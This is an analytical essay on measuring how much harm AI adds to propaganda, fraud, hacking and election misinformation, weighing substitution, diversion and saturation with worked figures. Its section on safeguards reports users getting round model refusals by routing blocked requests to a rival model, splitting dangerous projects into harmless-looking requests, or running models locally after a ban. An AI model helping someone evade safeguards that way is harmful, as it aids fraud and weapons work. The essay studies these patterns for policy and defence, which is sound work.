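The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything it had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied articles with few changes, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original while the facts and pictures still matched other outlets' stories. Some articles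 also contained leftover notes from the model, including one that mentioned GPT-3.

After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues used the busier period as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch. If, for example, a site normally published 50 articles a day, fell to 20 during a slump and then rose to 120, its new output would be 2.4 times the normal level but 6 times the slump level.

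If AI caused the whole increase over the normal level, it accounts for 58% of the later articles (1.4/2.4). But the operators may have hired staff or received more money at the same time, and the slump suggests they were reorganising. They may also have adopted AI because they had already decided to expand. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other internal changes.

The war in Gaza also complicates the estimate, because it began less than three weeks after the switch and gave every news site more to publish. Data from a similar propaganda site that never adopted AI would have helped separate the war's effect from AI's, but the study has none. If such a site had increased its output by 50% over the same period, the ratio for AI would fall to 2.4/1.5, or 1.6, and the attributable share to 37.5%.

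#### Topics

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article is about a single topic and rises as it spreads over more:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as a greater diversity of topics. Strictly, an average over articles measures how mixed each article is. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero despite its variety.

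A separate classifier scored articles from June and October for particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. But the site had also changed its sources, and copying from Fox News would have changed its topics even without AI. Wack and colleagues suggest that AI made the new sources usable, because it could translate Russian articles and give mainstream ones the desired slant.

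#### Persuasion

To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period made people substantially more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible whichever period the article came from. Random assignment makes this a fairly clean comparison of the articles, but it compares AI rewriting with copying, since people wrote the source articles in both periods.

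AI therefore seems to have increased this operation's output without much changing the success rate per article. The harm probably rose by less than 2.4 times, because publishing more articles doesn't bring proportionally more readers. The operation's most successful stories were also invented, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people shared on social media. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. To estimate AI's share of the harm, researchers would need to know how many people would have believed the yacht story on a site with fewer articles.

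### The surge in recorded software flaws

The number of publicly recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by November 13, while another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The company says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

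A constant share may sound reassuring, but it implies that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too:

48,150 × 1.4% = 674

100,222 × 1.4% = 1,403

However, the share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). If 1.9% held for all of 2025, the number exploited rose 53%, from 915 to 1,403.

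Other lists of exploited flaws show different trends. Additions to the US government's list rose by 37% from a year earlier, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a 67% increase in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

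The share is hard to interpret because its denominator depends on record-keeping. According to the website Zero Day Clock, more organisations may now issue the official identifiers, so records can increase without any increase in flaws. The site therefore does not divide one count by the other. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws when Microsoft released the fixes.

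Exploitation also takes time to appear, so Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. This gives old and new flaws the same follow-up period. He found about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with his figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Compared with the 1.4% figure, these counts are better evidence that early exploitation had not kept pace with discovery, at least until June.

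#### Created or revealed?

Most of the flaws that AI finds in old code existed before anyone looked for them. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so there is no sign that these flaws are unusually dangerous. AI was involved in finding all 14, but whether it caused any harm depends on what would have happened to each flaw without AI.

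Attackers may already have known about a flaw before it was published. In the first half of 2026, 23% of newly exploited flaws showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, so publication can't have started those attacks. In other cases, the announcement or the fix may have shown attackers where to look. Google's researchers think that hackers may be using AI to study fixes and attack computers whose owners have not yet installed them, in which case AI could cause harm through a flaw that a person found.

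Finding a flaw can also prevent harm, because software makers can fix it before attackers exploit it. Suppose that AI finds 10,000 old flaws and attackers exploit 140 of them. Without AI, attackers would have discovered and exploited 60 of those 140 anyway, plus 100 of the other 9,860, which software makers have now fixed. AI has therefore reduced the number of exploited flaws from 160 to 140, even though 80 of the 140 are attributable to it. If software makers had worked more slowly and prevented only 50 of the 100, attackers would have exploited 190 flaws, 30 more than without AI. Recorded exploits of flaws found with AI would total 140 in the first case and 190 in the second, but neither total measures the change that AI made.

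## Substitution: when AI replaces methods already in use

In the last example, attackers would have exploited 60 of the 140 flaws even if nobody had used AI to find them. Many fraudsters and propagandists likewise use AI for something they would otherwise have done by other means. To correct for this substitution, an analyst calculates the net added harm, which is the harm from AI-assisted acts minus the harm the same offenders would have caused without AI.

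Suppose scammers send 1,000 AI-written messages and 3% succeed, resulting in 30 victims. Without AI, they would have written 800 messages by hand and 2% would have succeeded, resulting in 16 victims. AI therefore adds 14 victims, or 47% of the 30.

Better writing accounts for eight of the 14 additional victims, because the 800 messages that the scammers would have sent anyway now succeed 3% of the time instead of 2%. The 200 new messages account for the other six (200 × 3%). The order of the calculation changes this split but not the total. If the analyst adds the new messages first, at the old success rate, they account for four victims and better writing for ten.

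An experiment on success rates would miss part of this. The risk ratio is 1.5, so the formula (RR − 1)/RR, which assumes a fixed number of attempts, attributes only ten of the 30 victims to AI. Allowing for a change in that number gives

net added share = 1 − (attempts without AI / attempts with AI) / RR = 1 − 0.8/1.5 = 47%

| Messages scammers would have sent without AI | Victims without AI | Net added victims | Share of the 30 |
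|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 800 | 16 | 14 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, AI leads scammers to send fewer but better messages, and the number of victims stays the same.

"Other means" can include other crimes. If each victim loses $1,000, the 14 extra victims lose $14,000. Suppose the person behind the 200 new messages used to steal parcels worth $4,000 a month and has stopped. The net addition is $10,000. If AI also saves the experienced scammers a day a week, and they use that time for phone scams that take another $3,000, the net addition rises to $13,000.

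The hardest number to find is how many attempts offenders would have made without AI. The closest evidence comes from crime prevention research on what offenders do when one method becomes harder.

### How often crime moves after prevention measures

When someone blocks one kind of crime, offenders may switch to another place, time, target, method or offence, which criminologists call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations allowed 572 checks for displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. Guerette and Bowers also looked for a fall in crimes that the measure did not target, which Clarke and Weisburd call diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*.

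| What could change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| **All** | **572** | **26%** | **27%** |

An offender who switches to another tool after losing access to an AI model has changed method, so the 22% is the closest figure. But it is the share of checks that found displacement, which could be very different from the share of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. If four projects each prevented 100 crimes, and 20 crimes reappeared elsewhere after one of them, a reviewer would observe displacement in 25% of the projects, although only 5% of the crimes had moved.

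In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved. Displacement may be greater than these studies found, because offenders can move to places without data or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

Whether offenders switch depends on how motivated they are, how familiar the alternatives are, and how many opportunities remain. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to look for something else. Even so, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had moved to other crimes that were likely alternatives.

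### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorists appear to have switched much more readily. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Hijackings had averaged more than 16 a quarter worldwide. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack as well, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each type of attack can depend on recent attacks of every type. In its simplest form, the equation for type i is

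yᵢ(t) = aᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ yⱼ(t − 1) + cᵢD(t) + εᵢ(t)

Here yᵢ(t) is the number of attacks of type i in quarter t, and D is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards. The coefficient cᵢ is the change in yᵢ when D goes from 0 to 1, and the bᵢⱼ terms carry that change into later quarters.

*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that the metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve planes and seven more assassinations. Someone who counted only hijackings would conclude that the detectors had prevented 14 attacks a quarter, when the total for the three types rose by about five.

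The number of attacks doesn't measure harm, since a hijacking can endanger far more people than an assassination. Substitute attacks can also be worse than the ones they replace. After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected compounds rose. Sandler considers those assassinations more harmful to society than the attacks the fortifications prevented.

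As with the studies of ChatGPT's release, the metal detector estimates are weakened by other changes that happened at about the same time as the detectors were introduced. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to punish or return hijackers. A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates prevention measures. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not independent tests.

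An organised scam centre probably resembles a terrorist group more than a casual shoplifter, because it has trained staff, running costs and a strong reason to continue. Another chatbot would also be familiar to its staff, because it accepts the same typed requests. I therefore expect such centres to switch tools in far more than 22% of cases, and people who misuse a chatbot on impulse to give up more often.

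The reasoning about the metal detectors, which made one method harder, also suggests that when AI makes a method easier, some of the growth in AI-assisted crime comes from offenders who have switched from other methods. An analyst should therefore count the decline in those methods too.

### AI in place of existing staff

AI developers' reports on the offenders they catch give some idea of what AI is replacing. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scam networks the company banned in 2025 were fitting AI into schemes they already ran, mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, also had ChatGPT draw up work schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar office work in an influence campaign, where the accounts involved had ChatGPT extract usernames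 and format data for worksheets.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given the hacking groups it investigated new offensive abilities. But a tool that adds no new abilities can still increase harm if it lets hackers make more attempts.

A year later, the cases were more ambitious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, but for most cases it describes the work AI did and gives no estimate of that difference. Some examples:

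- A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It now has a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.
- People working for Russian state media used Claude to write and edit stories at a rate that would normally take a team of trained staff.
- One consultant used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

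Replacing staff with AI doesn't always add harm. If the Chinese unit's analysts would have written the same reports, AI mostly saved the government money. It added harm if the unit now investigates more people, or if the former analysts moved on to other surveillance. The Malian consultant may have had no team to replace. If the government would not have paid for one, AI accounts for all of the system's harm, but it accounts for much less if the government would have hired a foreign contractor.

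One fraud case has enough detail for a rough calculation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas in the feed, to make video calls and convince users that the apps were genuine.

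A worker who can send one message a minute for ten hours a day can send 8,400 in two weeks. At that rate, the AI's 2.36 million messages would have taken about 280 people. If the studio would have hired all 280, AI reduced its wage bill but added few conversations. If it could have afforded only 70, three-quarters of the conversations were new. The studio's finances would help show which case is closer to the truth, but nobody has published them.

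### What the banned accounts leave out

The developers can describe only accounts they have detected, and they choose which of those to write about. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". Larger samples are also limited to detected accounts. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and its safeguards or investigators had caught all of them.

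Suppose 1,000 offenders use a model, 900 of them for routine work they already did and 100 for something they could not do before. The developer detects 50% of the second group but only 5% of the first, because a routine request, such as translating a message, looks innocent. It therefore finds 50 offenders with new abilities and 45 doing routine work. New abilities appear in 53% of the detected cases, although only 10% of all the offenders gained any.

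Detected accounts could instead understate how useful AI is, because skilled offenders may escape detection by dividing a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen did this with some success.

Developers also know little about what happens outside their own products. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a Cambodian romance scam using evidence that came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The company thinks targeted advertising was a key reason the scam found victims. In the influence campaigns it studied, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, depending mainly on which account posted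 them.

To estimate substitution, investigators would need records from before and after an operation adopted AI, as researchers had for the propaganda site DC Weekly. Payrolls and message logs seized from a scam centre could show whether it dismissed its translators or kept them and contacted more people.

### When a safeguard sends offenders elsewhere

Substitution also limits what a safeguard can achieve. If a company blocks the 1,000 AI-written scams, some scammers will carry on by other means. The diversion rate, d, is the share of blocked attempts that go ahead anyway:

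victims prevented = blocked attempts × (success rate with the model − d × success rate with the alternative)

The table shows the result if every scammer responds in the same way. The diversion and success rates are invented.

| Response to the block | Diversion rate | Success rate | Remaining victims | Victims prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0% | – | 0 | 30 |
| Copy templates found with a search engine | 80% | 1.5% | 12 | 18 |
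| Write by hand | 80% | 2% | 16 | 14 |
| Hire a writer | 60% | 3% | 18 | 12 |
| Use a weaker model | 100% | 2.5% | 25 | 5 |
| Use an equally good rival model | 90% | 3% | 27 | 3 |

In practice, scammers would respond in different ways. Suppose they move 500 of the attempts to the rival model, 200 to the weaker one and 100 to handwritten messages, and abandon the other 200. That leaves 15 + 5 + 2 = 22 victims, so the safeguard protects eight people. If it blocks only 60% of the attempts and scammers respond in the same proportions, it protects about five.

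There are clear examples of diversion. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In Mali, the surveillance system kept running after a ban because it used models on its own computers.

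These examples show that determined users can switch, but they don't give a diversion rate, because people who give up after a refusal leave nothing for investigators to find. Companies could get a minimum figure by sharing banned users' identifiers and counting how many of those users reappear on any of their services within, say, 30 days. That count would miss people who moved to a model on their own computer or hired someone.

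### Cost, delay and lost skill

A safeguard can prevent harm even when alternatives to AI exist, because the alternatives may cost more. Suppose a successful scam brings in $100. At a 2% success rate, a handwritten message earns $2 on average. In the phishing calculation earlier, half an hour of skilled work cost $2.75, so a scammer who wrote each message separately would lose an average of 75 cents per message. If money is his only motive, he will probably stop. He would have continued if he could have used AI messages that cost 14 cents and earned $3 on average.

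Delay also prevents some harm. If a group harms 30 people a month and needs ten days to switch to an equally good model, a ban spares ten people, or two if switching takes only two days, before the group returns to its old level. Evaluating the ban only while the group is switching would greatly exaggerate its lasting effect. Sandler reports that terrorism similarly fell after Israeli raids on Palestinian bases but returned to its previous average within three quarters.

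The alternative may also be less capable. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher studying dangerous strains of bird flu used only the company's weakest class of models, because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. In a project with many steps, even a moderate loss of capability can greatly reduce the chance of success. Someone with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps with a strong model has a 33% chance of completing all five (0.8⁵). With a weaker model and a 60% chance at each step, the chance falls to 8%. The safeguard would then prevent about three-quarters of the successes even if everyone switched to the weaker model.

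The company has to weigh these benefits against the safeguard's drawbacks, including refusals of legitimate requests. Diversion can also do harm, because a developer can no longer monitor or report offenders who move to a model on their own computers.

Suppose blocking the 1,000 scams costs $6,000, each victim would lose $1,000, and scammers can switch to a rival model with the same 3% success rate. The safeguard has to protect six of the 30 victims to cover its cost, so it breaks even at a diversion rate of 80%. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, the break-even rate would be much closer to 100%.

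## Saturation: when more attempts add little harm

Even after correcting for substitution, an analyst may find that AI has led to many new attempts. Those attempts can still add little harm if something else they depend on is scarce.

Suppose scammers share a list of 1,000 people, 100 of whom would pay $1,000 if a message reached them. Each message goes to someone on the list at random, and nobody pays twice. The chance that V messages all miss a particular person is (1 − 1/1,000)^V, which is almost exactly e^(−V/1,000). The expected harm is therefore

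H = Hmax(1 − e^(−V/k))

Hmax is the greatest possible harm, here $100,000. V is the number of attempts, and k is a scale constant, here 1,000 attempts. When k is smaller, harm levels off after fewer attempts.

| Attempts | Expected harm | Increase if attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | $63,200 | 37% |
| 3,000 | $95,000 | 5% |
| 6,000 | $99,800 | 0.2% |

While attempts are few, doubling them almost doubles the harm, so multiplying volume by a fixed success rate estimates harm well. But after 3,000 messages, about 95 of the 100 people have paid, and another 3,000 can add only about five more victims. If scammers sent the second 3,000 only because they had AI, AI accounts for half of the attempts but less than 5% of the harm.

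AI could instead make the messages more convincing. If 200 people on the list would then pay instead of 100, Hmax and the harm at any number of attempts both double. A more persuasive model can therefore increase harm even where the curve is flat and more attempts would add little.

### What runs short in fraud and weapons

Fraudsters can run out of people who will believe them, or of safe ways to collect the money. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argued that collecting the money was the real limit on theft from American bank accounts. A thief with a customer's password can't simply send himself the balance, because the bank can reverse the transfer once the customer complains. He needs a money mule, an accomplice who often doesn't know the money is stolen.

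In one example, $100 goes from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $10 as commission and wires $90 abroad to the thief. The bank later refunds the victim, as American rules require, and takes the $100 back from the mule. The thief still has the $90, and the mule has lost $90.

If a gang has passwords for 1,000 accounts but only enough mules to empty 50, it can rob 50 accounts. It could rob the same 50 with 2,000 passwords, or with 500. This limit is more abrupt than the exponential curve:

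accounts robbed = the smaller of (accounts with stolen passwords, accounts the mules can empty)

Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small reduction in password theft would not reduce fraud at all. By the same reasoning, an AI model that only helped thieves steal more passwords would not increase fraud, but one that helped them recruit money mules would.

They cite the low price of stolen passwords, which sold for only about 5% of the money in the accounts, although they had earlier blamed that price on sellers who cheat their buyers. They also cite phishing data from 2007, when 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal and the four largest American financial firms by assets together attracted less than 1% of attacks. One of those firms, Fidelity, managed far more money than PayPal handled and asked customers only for a username and password, but it was much harder to get money out of a Fidelity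 account. PayPal's customers may also have been easier to find, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The argument relies on American refund rules, and Florêncio and Herley started from them again in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. His objection affects who loses the money, but a thief who robs a business still has to get the money out of the bank.

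A bigger difficulty today is that many victims send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. In those scams, the number of people who will believe the story may matter more than the number of money mules.

For biological weapons, the scarce things are materials and hands-on skill. In the large laboratory trial described earlier, AI seemed to help novices get started, but no more of them finished than novices without it. A group that can't keep cells alive gains nothing from another written plan. However, saturation applies only to the help each group receives. If AI encourages more groups to try, each brings its own small chance of having a skilled member, so the total risk keeps rising unless they all need the same scarce material.

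### The demand for misinformation

Propagandists need attention and people willing to believe them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that both are scarcer than false stories, so a larger supply should change little. Extra supply would matter if people wanted misinformation they could not find, but false stories are already plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, active group reads most of them, and its members stand out for their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than better access. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

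Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better fakes would make much difference, because propagandists could already use Photoshop, most people would never see the improved versions, and AI can help honest journalists too. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation, because reliable content is so much more common.

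That is a high bar for misinformation to become dominant, but the marginal risk from AI can be large even if misinformation never reaches it. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable stories for every false one. If AI doubles the appeal of false stories and they read two instead, misinformation rises only from about 2% to 4% of their reading, but the harm doubles if it is proportional to the number of false stories read.

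Their argument about personalisation has held up less well than their argument about quantity. They wrote that language models had no direct information about users, which limited how well a model could tailor a message. Phishing tools now look up each recipient online, and in the experiment on 7,700 people this raised click rates at low cost. Political opinions may be harder to change. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) still found that AI-driven targeting had limited effects in campaigns.

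The demand argument is harder to apply to conversation. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative. The dating-app studio described earlier has since used AI personas to deceive people in this way for money. People who enjoy talking to a chatbot give it far more attention than they would give a false news story, so such chatbots could increase demand as well as supply.

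So far, few people seem to use chatbots for election news. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes data showing that people ask for political facts much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for.

AI may also make it easier to reach people, which Simon, Altay and Mercier identify as the real bottleneck. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October 2026 report that it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to write the articles and create seven imaginary reporters. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations, said the work was convincing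 enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Those outlets already had readers, so the operatives did not have to find their own. Publication does not show how many people read or believed the stories.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets. In a country with few independent outlets, false stories might fill a gap that reliable reporting fills elsewhere. AI could also do more good there by supplying accurate information that people lack. But its accuracy may depend on the language. Bode and Groome describe one researcher's finding that AI models answered questions about American voting procedures less accurately in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

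### AI content in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Simon and Altay conclude that older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI in the elections of 2024, which many people had expected AI to disrupt. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* similarly found that many viral fakes in the American campaign were "cheap fakes", real recordings edited deceptively without AI.

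The lack of a visible effect in 2024 is weak evidence of saturation, because there was so little AI content, at least in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads that year. American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in total. Results at such a low volume cannot show where the saturation curve flattens.

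The 2026 midterms were a better test. The table combines figures from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (both 2026) with later totals from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

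| Total published or counted up to | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 campaign | – | Under $50,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| November 12, 2026 | – | $187 million |

The 2026 total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but the exact multiple is unreliable. The project called its count a new line of analysis in May 2026, so it may have searched less thoroughly for AI in earlier ads. It finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, and says it certainly misses some. In September, 69% of the AI ads it had identified carried no disclaimer.

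Republican campaigns and groups paid for 88% of the spending up to October 11, and the party then suffered heavy losses. In Texas, James Talarico won the Senate race after his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad with an AI-generated version of him writing in a Bible with a crayon. The ads did not appear to have decided votes, according to both *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) and *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (CNA, 2026).

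Election results alone can't establish that. The deepfake ads might have reduced Talarico's margin of victory, or they might have helped him by annoying voters. Still, the results make a very large effect in the Republicans' favour unlikely, which fits older research. Simon and Altay cite 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how people voted in American general elections.

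The spending figures also show how little AI changed distribution, the scarce step in political advertising. By October 11, campaigns had paid about $620,000 per AI ad to broadcast or promote it. AI can make an ad cheaper to produce, but the campaign still has to buy the airtime, which it would probably have filled with an ordinary ad otherwise. Political ad spending had reached almost $3 billion by August 9, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the $80 million in AI ad spending identified by early September was less than 3% of the total.

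Votes may be the wrong measure of harm, though. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will begin to doubt real images, and CNA's experts also pointed to division and lost trust. This kind of harm doesn't require a fake. In 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that a video montage of his gaffes was AI-generated. If voters believed him because they knew such fakes were possible, AI caused harm even though nobody used it, and a count of AI-involved cases would miss that harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians also denied real evidence before modern AI, as Trump did with the "Access Hollywood" tape, and that partisanship largely determines whether people believe the denial.

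### When defenders fall behind

Harm can also grow faster than attempts. Suppose a website's moderators can check 1,000 harmful posts a day and remove 95% of those they check. Any harmful posts beyond the first 1,000 stay up. The remaining posts share readers' limited attention, so their harm follows the saturation curve with k = 1,000.

| Harmful posts a day | Posts that stay up | Harm as a share of the maximum |
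|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 65% |
| 4,000 | 3,050 | 95% |
| 8,000 | 7,050 | 99.9% |

Doubling the number of posts from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the harm by 13 because the extra posts overwhelm the moderators. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 adds only 5% because readers have no attention left. An analyst with data from only the top or bottom of the table would badly misjudge the middle.

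Fraud investigators can fall behind in the same way. Florêncio and Herley explain that a bank can catch a mule by asking other banks whether the money he received looks suspicious. A mule who forwards $500 a day and lasts ten days moves $5,000. If the bank has so many cases that it takes 20 days to reach him, he moves $10,000, and the same number of mules can empty twice as many accounts. More attempts can therefore raise the limit that the supply of mules places on fraud.

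The volunteers and companies that maintain software face a similar problem. If a team can fix 10 flaws a week and AI helps people report 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and attackers may find some of those flaws before the team fixes them. Recorded flaws surged in 2026, but by June early exploitation had not risen to match, so either maintainers were keeping up or attackers lacked something else they needed.

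Defenders can use AI too, but it helps more with some tasks than others. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves. Moderators therefore can't rely on a general chatbot to tell real images from fake ones. Bode and Groome report that even election officials with access to AI tools often lack the skills or time to use them well.

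AI can also cause a sudden increase in harm by supplying whatever was scarce. A gang with 1,000 stolen passwords but only enough money mules to rob 50 accounts gains nothing from more passwords. If AI helped it recruit twice as many mules, it could rob 100 accounts, and it could keep growing this way until it had used all 1,000 passwords.

### Telling the curves apart

If analysts can measure both attempts and harm at two dates, they can calculate an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in harm for each 1% change in attempts:

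elasticity = ln(H₂/H₁) / ln(V₂/V₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that harm grows in proportion to attempts. An elasticity below 1 suggests saturation, and one above 1 suggests that harm is accelerating. In the moderation example, the elasticity is 3.7 between 1,000 and 2,000 posts and 0.07 between 4,000 and 8,000.

For comparison, Simon and Altay cite a review of consumer advertising from 1940 to 2004 that found an average elasticity of sales to advertising of 0.12. If that held over a large change, doubling a company's advertising would raise its sales by about 9% (2^0.12 = 1.09). Advertising differs from propaganda, but both depend on people's limited attention.

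Like other comparisons over time, elasticity can reflect causes besides AI. More specific measurements can help to identify the cause:

| Measurement as attempts increase | If harm is saturating | If harm is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of readers per false story | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Price of a stolen password, relative to the account balance | Stays low or falls | Rises, because thieves can empty more accounts |
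| Time moderators take to remove a harmful post | Stays about the same | Lengthens |
| Share of reported software flaws that attackers exploit before a fix | Stays level or falls | Rises |

Recorded harm can be especially misleading when investigators are overwhelmed. A fraud unit that can process 1,000 complaints a month will record 1,000 cases whether it receives 1,000 or 5,000. Its statistics would level off while real harm kept growing, and an analyst could mistake the backlog for saturation. Counting unopened complaints would distinguish the two.

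Even a real plateau in harm may end. Simon, Altay and Mercier give journalists and fact-checkers much of the credit for keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, but The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Meta and X have since replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. If those notes work less well, evidence from before the change will understate the harm extra misinformation can do now.

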